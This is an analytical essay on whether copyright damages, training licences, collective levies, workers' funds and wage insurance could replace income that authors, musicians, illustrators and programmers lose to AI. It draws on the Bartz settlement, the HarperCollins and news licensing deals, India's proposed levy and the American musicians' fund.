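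Machine translation was already affecting translators' employment before chatbots. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets where people adopted Google Translate at different rates, and estimated that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translation jobs between 2010 and 2023. People who might have filled those jobs would have trouble proving a loss in court because they never held them.

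The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found in 2025 that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly a fifth from its peak in late 2022. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring could explain part of the fall among programmers. Developers at the start of their careers also have the least published code to sue over.

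A large Danish study found that large language models had practically no effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists and software developers, to government records. They could rule out average changes of more than about 1 per cent. Their data stop in 2024, before coding agents became common, and an average near zero can hide a few people who lost all their earnings.

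The figures for musicians are mostly forecasts. CISAC, an international federation of royalty-collecting societies, predicted in 2024 that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It represents the people who would lose that money. The streaming service Deezer reported in late 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of its daily uploads but only about 0.5 per cent of listening. That suggests listeners had not yet switched to AI music in large numbers, though Deezer's figures don't cover advertising jingles and background music, which producers commission directly.

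Together, these studies suggest that many freelancers have lost some income and a smaller number of people have lost most of theirs. A flat payment per book would not match the losses of either group.

### The income from a fund like Bartz

A simple formula shows what a settlement is worth as income:

yearly income per person = (fund − costs) × creators' share ÷ (recipients × years covered)

The years covered are those in which the payment has to replace earnings. Anthropic's copying ran from 2021 to August 2025, so four years is a reasonable choice for *Bartz*. After costs, and with interest on the earlier instalments, the fund has about $1.41 billion for copyright owners. If authors receive half on average, their share is about $705 million. Their proportion could be higher because self-published authors keep everything, or lower because some contracts give authors less than half.

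The number of recipients is harder to establish. Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reported that nearly 120,000 authors and other copyright holders had asked for money. Jane Friedman's *High claim rate in Anthropic lawsuit* puts the exact figure in April at 119,876 claims, covering 440,490 works. The number of authors who receive money could be well above or below the number of claims, because a publisher can file one claim for thousands of titles, and the Authors Guild points out that an author who never filed still gets her share if her publisher did.

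The table includes one case with 250,000 recipients, a figure chosen only to test the effect of a higher number.

| Creators' share | Recipients | Years covered | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 119,876 | 1 | $5,880 |
| Half | 119,876 | 4 | $1,470 |
| All | 119,876 | 4 | $2,940 |
| Half | 250,000 | 4 | $710 |

Even the figure in the first row, which treats the whole payment as one year's income, is less than an eighth of $50,000. The averages also overstate what most authors receive, because authors with many books raise the average. An author with one traditionally published book gets the equivalent of $392 a year for four years.

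The payment looks larger when compared with what authors earn from books, partly because those earnings are so low. In the Authors Guild's 2023 survey, the median full-time author had earned $10,000 from books the year before, or $20,000 including related work such as teaching and talks. The $1,568 payment equals about two months of that author's book income. The median among all the authors surveyed, including part-timers, was $2,000 from books, so the payment would equal more than nine months of book income.

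### How much displaced workers would need

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December. Paying each of these workers $50,000 a year would cost $10.4 billion annually. The money left for copyright owners in the *Bartz* settlement would cover seven weeks of that, and the authors' half would cover 25 days. Even the $9 billion that programmers suing GitHub claimed in 2022, as LWN reported, would not have covered one year, and their DMCA claim has since failed.

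The layoff count is a rough guide to need. It leaves out freelancers, who lose commissions without being laid off, and includes people who have since found other jobs. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. According to Goldman, AI is reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, where few people own the copyright in what they produce at work.

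The developers could probably afford to pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, an annual rate of $68 billion. The next table compares that rate with the cost under different assumptions. The third row shows the cost if only one in ten laid-off workers owned copyrights that developers had infringed, and the last shows the cost if displacement grew to a million people.

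| People supported | Yearly payment to each | Total cost per year | Share of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208,000 | $50,000 | $10.4 billion | 15% |
| 208,000 | $25,000 | $5.2 billion | 8% |
| 20,800 | $50,000 | $1.04 billion | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $50,000 | $50 billion | 74% |

Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Other large developers would presumably share the bill, though, so the industry as a whole could afford the amounts in the first three rows. The *Bartz* money could support everyone in the third case for about 16 months, but a court could not spend it that way because it belongs to the copyright owners of about 450,000 books, most of whom have probably not lost their jobs.

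### Whether damages can do the work of wages

Unlike workers with a monthly wage, authors awaiting payment in *Bartz* could not know when the money would arrive or roughly how much it would be. In March 2026, when owners had claimed 54 per cent of the listed books, the expected payment was about $4,876 a book. By mid-April, before the judge cut the lawyers' fees, further claims had reduced the estimate to about $2,931. An author who had budgeted on the March figure would have had to plan for 40 per cent less.

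The payments also come late. The first reached writers in late November 2026, 27 months after the suit began and more than five years after Anthropic's first LibGen download. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that payment took longer for disputed books and for books whose owners had not supplied payment details. *Bartz* was a fast case. In McKernan's suit, the judge will not consider certifying a class until September 2027, more than four years after the missed rent.

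Someone who expects an award can sometimes borrow against it from a litigation funder, which takes part of the proceeds if the case succeeds. The loan might cover a few months' rent, but the funder charges for the risk of losing, and few funders would back a claim worth $1,568.

A payment for a copied book also poorly matches what its author has lost. Suppose a professor's sole-authored textbook and a novelist's self-published romance are both on the *Bartz* list, and the professor's contract gives him half the payment. He receives $1,568 although he has lost no income to AI. The novelist receives $3,136, whether her yearly sales have fallen by ten copies or by 3,000. Awards for actual loss would fit better, but proving each loss would cost too much for most small claims.

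Many displaced workers would get nothing. The illustrator has no share in *Bartz* for her covers, and the programmer has none for his code. An employer that owns its workers' output can choose to share the money with them. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wizards of the Coast, which owns about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright, is giving its roughly $1.2 million to the writers. Copyright law did not require this, and a company under financial pressure might keep the money.

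According to a passage on the website of the technology critic Molly White, requiring a copyright licence for AI training will not stop companies from using AI to erode creative workers' wages, and the companies bringing these suits often treat such workers badly themselves. The passage recommends labour rights instead, citing the Writers Guild's 2023 strike. Collective bargaining would fit salaried animators and staff programmers better than copyright does, because they can bargain over their jobs without owning their work. It offers less to a freelancer with dozens of clients, and freelancers who agree on common prices can be liable for price-fixing under American antitrust law.

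### How suits remove their own basis

Damages could replace a wage only if developers kept infringing, and each large payment gives them a reason to stop. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over 482,460 books. Buying and scanning second-hand copies, at an assumed $10 each, would have cost less than $5 million. Anthropic had changed how it acquired books before it was sued, so the suit did not cause the change. But Alsup's rulings showed other developers that one way of acquiring books could cost hundreds of times as much as another.

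Developers have also bought licences. The EFF describes the suits as "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations" and says developers are signing as many licensing deals as they can to head off further cases. A licence pays the owner but ends her claim over the uses it covers. Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win, It Will Further Entrench Big Tech* predicted that winning would bring creators only "a tiny one-time payment", which large companies could afford and small rivals could not. *Bartz* paid authors more than the few pennies Techdirt expected, but only for past conduct. The prediction about rivals is also plausible, since a start-up could not have survived a bill of that size.

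Programmers may have fewer copyright claims to bring in the future. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software While Re-Inventing Open Source?* argues that coding tools can now cheaply write software that uses completely different code to do the same job as an existing program. If that is right, a company that wants a program like our programmer's address sorter doesn't need to copy his 40 lines. The title goes too far, because copying code still infringes, but he would have fewer copies to sue over while the tools that replaced him kept improving.

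Claims over outputs could last longer. A developer that buys every book can still release a model that reproduces one, and each new model may have memorised different passages. But with one statutory award per book, extra copies would not increase the novelist's damages. To collect again, she would have to prove a new infringement after the first case ended. By then the developer would know her titles and could filter them from its outputs. If it ignored them, a jury would have good reason to find the next infringement wilful. Further awards would therefore depend on the developer carelessly repeating an expensive mistake.

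Market dilution could give a romance novelist a more durable basis for claims. If an appeals court held that training on novels is not fair use because it floods the market with competing books, buying a copy would no longer protect the developer, and every new model trained on her work could give her a new claim. Developers would then have to pay for permission or leave her books out. If they left them out, she would have no further claim, even though books generated by a model trained on other people's romances could still take her readers. If they paid, she could receive money every year without suing, but the amount would depend on how much her books were worth to a developer, not on how much income she had lost.

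## Licences, levies and funds that could pay regularly

A developer has reason to buy a licence to train on a work if the licence costs less than the developer expects to lose from a lawsuit. Suppose its lawyers see a 20 per cent chance of losing $20,000 over our novelist's book. A licence is then worth $4,000 to the developer, plus the legal fees it avoids and the value of anything else she can supply, such as a clean digital file. If an appeals court later rules that training is fair use and the chance falls to 2 per cent, the licence is worth only $400 plus those extras. She can count on regular payments only while the threat of a lawsuit lasts, unless the developer needs new material from her or a law requires it to pay.

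Four arrangements could produce such payments.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and on what base | Who receives | Who sets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | One developer, for a named catalogue | The catalogue's owner | The owner, by contract with its authors |
| Collective licence | Any developer that buys it, for a fee or a share of revenue | Owners who have joined | A collecting society |
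| Compulsory payment | Every developer, on revenue, or every device maker, on sales | Owners, usually after registering | Legislators and collecting societies |
| Workers' fund | Companies that profit from the technology, on sales | People in the affected trade | A union or trustee |

### Direct licences

In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors to license their books for three years of AI training. Authors could refuse, and those who accepted would share the fee with HarperCollins, according to Publishers Weekly's *An AI Licensing Primer for Book Publishers* (2024). Microsoft was the buyer and would pay $5,000 a book, half of it to the author, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*. The author's $2,500 works out to about $833 a year.

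An author who accepted would get more than the $1,568 that the *Bartz* settlement pays for one traditionally published book, but only if Microsoft wanted her book. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, had qualms about the equal split but thought the price fairly attractive. She had earlier questioned whether training licences could raise enough money to interest authors.

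News publishers have obtained much larger sums. In May 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly as credit for using OpenAI's products. Amazon pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year to train on its articles and offer summaries through Alexa, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. The newspaper signed the deal while suing OpenAI. The yearly fee is nearly 1 per cent of the newspaper's 2024 revenue, according to To Vima's *Amazon to Pay New York Times at Least $20 Million a Year*.

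News is a better source of regular income than novels because it goes out of date. Amazon needs new articles to answer questions about current events, whereas Microsoft can get what it wants from a 2018 book in one training run. Microsoft may want a new licence for a later model, but only if it still thinks the law requires one.

Staff reporters have no automatic share of these fees, though *Le Monde* has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of its income from AI deals. Reddit's users get none of the roughly $60 million a year that Google agreed in 2024 to pay the site.

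Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a running list of deals updated in October 2026, describes the market as "robust and expanding". Many of the newer deals have no published price. The market also leaves out most individual creators. Serena Dederding of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers.

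Developers would struggle to license everyone in this way. At the HarperCollins price, licensing the 482,460 books on the *Bartz* list for three years would cost $2.4 billion, plus the expense of finding their owners and negotiating with them.

### Collective licences

A collecting society can reduce that second cost by selling one licence that covers many owners' works and dividing the fee among them. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) developed a British licence of this kind with a publishers' society and an authors' society, and planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. It covers the use of text only, for training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation. Publishers have to opt in and can still make direct deals, according to *AI and Publishing* by the law firm Wiggin.

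The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) already pays writers for photocopying, educational recordings and similar uses. Its figures give some idea of what a collective AI licence might bring them. In September 2026 it paid £12,402,911 to 31,569 members (ALCS, *September 2026 distribution*, 2026). The average payment was £393, but 60.6 per cent of recipients got between £10 and £100.

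ALCS pays out £46 million a year. If AI licences added the same amount again and ALCS divided it equally among its 130,000 members, each would receive about £354 a year, which might cover a writer's electricity bills for a few months.

Sweden's music society, STIM, began licensing AI companies in 2025. Songwriters receive money when a company trains on their songs and when people use the resulting music, according to CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose customers make covers and AI-generated songs. STIM represents more than 100,000 music creators and publishers, but RouteNote reported that the licence covers only works whose creators have consented and that it began as a pilot with a limited number of creators.

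STIM requires licensees to use attribution software so that it can divide the money. Songfox uses Sureel to trace each output to the original works so that their creators can earn from it, Desmarais (2025) reported. Attribution is the most doubtful part of the scheme, because every song in the training data adjusts the same weights, which makes it extremely hard to separate one song's influence from another's. Matthew Sag and two other American law professors told the US Copyright Office that nobody had shown an attribution technique to work on complex generative models. If they are right, STIM could pay the wrong songwriters.

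GEMA's *Two components* describes the two-part licence offered by GEMA, the German society that also won its case against OpenAI in Munich. GEMA published its terms in September 2024, asking for 30 per cent of a developer's net income, and sued OpenAI two months later. A developer therefore has to weigh the price of the licence against the cost of an injunction and damages.

Collecting societies may not all have the authority to sell these licences. *Licensing works for AI* (2026), in the legal journal *Lov & Data*, examines whether Nordic societies' practices comply with the EU directive that governs them. In Britain, demand for the licences depends on what the government does about text and data mining. If developers could copy any work whose owner had not opted out, they would have little reason to buy a licence for it. In January 2026 ministers had no way forward on a copyright exception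 with an opt-out, but they were about to test a national marketplace for licensing creative content, according to Hersey's *UK to launch AI copyright license market* (2026). In March a House of Lords committee urged them to rule out such an exception for commercial use and put licensing first (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

### Levies and compulsory licences

Legislators can also make payment compulsory. West Germany did this in 1965 with a levy on tape recorders, because nobody could police copying at home. Most EU countries now charge manufacturers and importers for devices or blank media that can store copies. Buyers may make private copies without permission, and collecting societies divide the money among rightsholders.

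Some levy money goes to the creative professions in general. France reserves a quarter of its levy for new work, live performance and training for artists. In 2013 the EU Court of Justice allowed Austria to put half of its levy into social and cultural institutions for rightsholders. Britain has no levy, but ALCS collects British writers' shares of foreign ones. Those shares came to £306,205 in its September 2026 distribution, or 2.5 per cent of the total.

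DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025) sets out a detailed proposal from a committee appointed by DPIIT, the Indian government department responsible for copyright. Developers could train AI on any work they can lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. Once a developer began to sell its system, it would pay a fixed percentage of its gross worldwide revenue from that system every year. Developers already earning money from systems trained on protected works would also have to pay. A government-appointed committee would set the rate and review it every three years, and the rate could be challenged in court. The proposal doesn't specify a rate, but it cites an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay 2 per cent of their advertising revenue.

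A single non-profit body would collect the money and divide it between text, music, pictures and other classes of work, in proportion to how much of each the developer had used. The society for each class would then pay every owner who had registered a work, including non-members. It could pay the same amount for every work or grade works by web traffic, licences sold, citations, awards and social media attention. In the committee's example, works in the top grade share 60 per cent of the money, the middle grade 30 per cent and the bottom grade 10 per cent.

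Suppose 1,000 books share a million rupees, with 100 in the top grade, 300 in the middle and 600 at the bottom. A top book earns 6,000 rupees, a middle one 1,000 and a bottom one about 167. An equal split would give each book 1,000 rupees. Our self-published romance novelist would probably be in the bottom grade.

If other countries copied India in charging worldwide revenue, the same revenue would be charged many times. Twenty countries that each took 2 per cent would together take 40 per cent. A levy on sales within each country would avoid this.

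The proposal had stalled by late 2026. The committee had promised a second paper by February but had still not prepared one in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). In Delhi on 24 July, Justice Amit Bansal refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI, holding provisionally that the company's training fell within an exception in Indian law. He thought it would be "economically unviable" to develop a language model if it needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. This reasoning counts against individual licences more than against a single levy, but his view of the exception gives developers less reason to accept either.

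Two 2025 studies for the European Parliament recommended compulsory payment. One proposed a right to remuneration that creators could not sign away and that collecting societies would administer. The other favoured a compulsory licence with a royalty "at the lowest level that restores maintenance of creative supply", as DPIIT's committee quotes it. A rate set on that principle would keep new books and songs coming, but it would not replace the earnings of people who had lost work. In March 2026 the Parliament called for fair payment in a non-binding resolution, but it rejected a global licence that would have let developers train on everything for a flat fee. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, and the mining exception, which requires no payment, remained in force.

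In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill that would make commercial developers pay for the protected works they train on. Copyright owners could negotiate alone or through a collecting society, and unlike owners under the Indian proposal, they could refuse to let their works be used. To become law, the bill also needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

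### The American musicians' fund

American musicians once won a levy on recordings that paid musicians whether or not they had played on them. In the 1920s, cinemas hired thousands of musicians to accompany silent films. Talking pictures then eliminated about 22,000 of these jobs, the American Federation of Musicians estimated, and created only a few hundred for musicians who recorded soundtracks. Jukeboxes and radio stations that played records further reduced live work.

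Musicians first went to court. The bandleader Paul Whiteman tried to stop radio stations from playing his records, but in 1940 the Second Circuit held that he could not control a record's use once someone had bought it. The musicians' union then turned to a strike, and its president, James Petrillo, ordered members to stop making records from 1 August 1942. Decca gave in after 13 months, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, in November 1944.

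The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents for most records they sold, depending on the price. The union spent the money hiring musicians at its standard wages to play free concerts in places such as parks, schools and veterans' hospitals. A musician did not have to own anything or prove that he had lost a job because of a record.

The fund collected roughly $4.5 million by the end of 1947. If all of it had gone to the 22,000 musicians who lost cinema jobs, each would have received about $50 a year, less than a big-city theatre musician earned in a week in the 1920s. Split among the union's roughly 140,000 wartime members, it would have come to about $8 a year each. The fund paid for many concerts but did not restore the careers musicians had lost.

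In 1947 Congress banned employers from paying into union-controlled funds like this one. After a second recording ban in 1948, the companies and the union put the money under an independent trustee, and the successor fund still pays for free concerts. Musicians who made the recordings came to resent the fund, and in 1956 studio players in Los Angeles rebelled because Petrillo was sending it money they thought they had earned. Two years later a rival union won the right to represent them at the film studios. A modern fund could face the same quarrel between people whose works trained a model and people who need help because of the model.

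It would also be harder to win. Record companies needed musicians for every new recording, so a strike threatened their business. If illustrators stopped drawing, image generators would keep working, and the publishers who still commission illustrators would suffer first. Screenwriters and actors have more power because studios still need them, but they bargain with the studios, which are often customers of the AI developers.

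### What a levy of 1 per cent would pay

A 1 per cent levy on Anthropic's annual revenue rate of $68 billion would raise $680 million. If administration cost a tenth of that, $612 million would remain. The table divides that sum equally, first among copyright owners and then among displaced workers.

| Who shares the money | Number | Each receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| Books on the *Bartz* list | 482,460 | $1,269 |
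| All the different books in the two pirate libraries, by the estimate given earlier | 4.2 million | $146 |
| American workers whose layoffs companies attributed to AI | 208,000 | $2,942 |
| One in ten of those workers | 20,800 | $29,423 |

The second row is a better guide than the first because a levy could include books whose owners had not registered them before the copying. An author who split the payment equally with a publisher would get $73. Even that is too high, because the calculation leaves nothing for pictures, music, news articles or code.

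Workers receive more per person in the table because there are fewer of them, but the average of $2,942 is still only about 6 per cent of a $50,000 salary. If including other developers' revenue tripled the revenue base, the average would rise to $8,827.

A levy has an advantage over a settlement because it raises money every year and raises more as the industry grows. But if AI revenue and the number of displaced workers both doubled, the amount per worker would stay the same.

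### Consent, small payments and large owners

India's committee found that neither side wanted a compulsory licence. Every content industry representative in its consultation favoured voluntary licensing, and most technology companies wanted a blanket exception with no payment. Spain's government also proposed a collective AI licence, which would have covered authors who had not joined the society selling it, but withdrew the plan in January 2025 after creators protested.

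Many creators object to the use itself, not just to the lack of payment. Under the Indian scheme, an illustrator who doesn't want to help build an image generator would have to accept a few rupees for doing so. The committee answered that being able to refuse mostly benefits large companies, which have the lawyers to negotiate and the means to check whether developers respect an opt-out. This answer is fairly strong for an illustrator who has already lost work. Refusing won't bring back her clients if the developer can train on other people's drawings, but a levy would at least pay her something.

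Takshashila's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), a submission from an Indian policy institute, recommends an opt-out for public material and commercial licences for private datasets. It argues that the committee's scheme would slow innovation and fail the creators it was meant to help. The paper's alternative would preserve consent but leave small creators outside a market of large deals, as Dederding described.

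Payments under a broad levy would often be tiny. The levy could still be worthwhile, because most people would want even a small payment, and societies such as ALCS already send thousands of people less than £100. But checking who owns a drawing may cost more than the drawing's share of the levy. A fund can avoid this by making fewer, larger payments, though it then has to choose who gets them.

The law professor Arul George Scaria thinks only large owners, such as music labels and major publishers, would gain financially from India's scheme. A label that owns 100,000 recordings would collect 100,000 shares, and the musicians would receive whatever their contracts give them. Legislators can limit this by reserving part of the money for creators. German writers won a larger share in 2016, when the Federal Court of Justice held that the collecting society VG Wort could not automatically give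 publishers up to half of the levy money. An EU directive later let countries restore a publishers' share.

Even if publishers took no share, a few writers would receive much of the money. ALCS pays the writers' share, yet the 0.4 per cent of members who got more than £10,000 in September, about 126 people, must have received at least a tenth of the total. The 60.6 per cent who got £100 or less received at most 15 per cent. Popular writers earn more from such schemes because people copy their work more often. That seems fair as payment for use, but it does little for someone whose commissions have disappeared.

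Payments can also protect the biggest developers from competition. This is clearest with direct licences, since Amazon can afford $20 million a year for one newspaper and a new company cannot. India's committee tried to address this by charging nothing until a developer has revenue. It rejected the IT ministry's suggestion to exempt companies below a certain revenue, reasoning that they would pay little anyway.

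A charge on revenue can hurt a company that makes no profit. A levy of 1 per cent would have increased Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss by $170 million, or 30 per cent. Anthropic could raise the money from investors, but a start-up with similar margins might not survive. If a few large developers earn most of the revenue, exempting small ones would cost little, so the IT ministry's suggestion seems better than the committee's reply.

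### Wage insurance and general taxation

Scaria argues that the Indian scheme is in effect a tax on AI developers, and that a government that wants such a tax should call it one and distribute the money more widely. He also doubts that a compulsory licence makes sense for copying that may not infringe. Parliament can tax AI revenue even if every court decides that training is lawful, and it can spend the proceeds on translators, staff animators and customer service workers who own no copyright.

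Wage insurance would direct the money to lost earnings, by paying part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay. The United States had a small scheme for workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the fall in pay, up to $10,000 over two years, until Congress let the wider programme lapse in 2022. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the minimum age, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They estimated that the scheme paid for itself.

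Suppose a staff illustrator on $50,000 loses her job to an image generator and finds another that pays $35,000. Insurance that covered half the difference would pay her $7,500 a year. The $612 million from the 1 per cent levy could support about 81,600 people at that rate, and none of it would go to professors or publishers who had lost nothing.

Wage insurance would work less well for freelancers, who have no single wage to insure. A freelancer who loses half her clients over two years has no date of dismissal and would have to show from tax records that her income fell. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who find no new job, or graduates who never got a first one. They would need unemployment benefits, retraining or some other public support.

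In 2022 Ireland's government began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen at random from more than 8,000 eligible applicants. Each recipient got €16,900 a year, whether or not they owned valuable copyrights, and the payments cost about €34 million annually. Taxpayers rather than AI companies paid for the scheme, and most eligible applicants received nothing because the government limited the number of places. In 2025 the government announced a permanent scheme.
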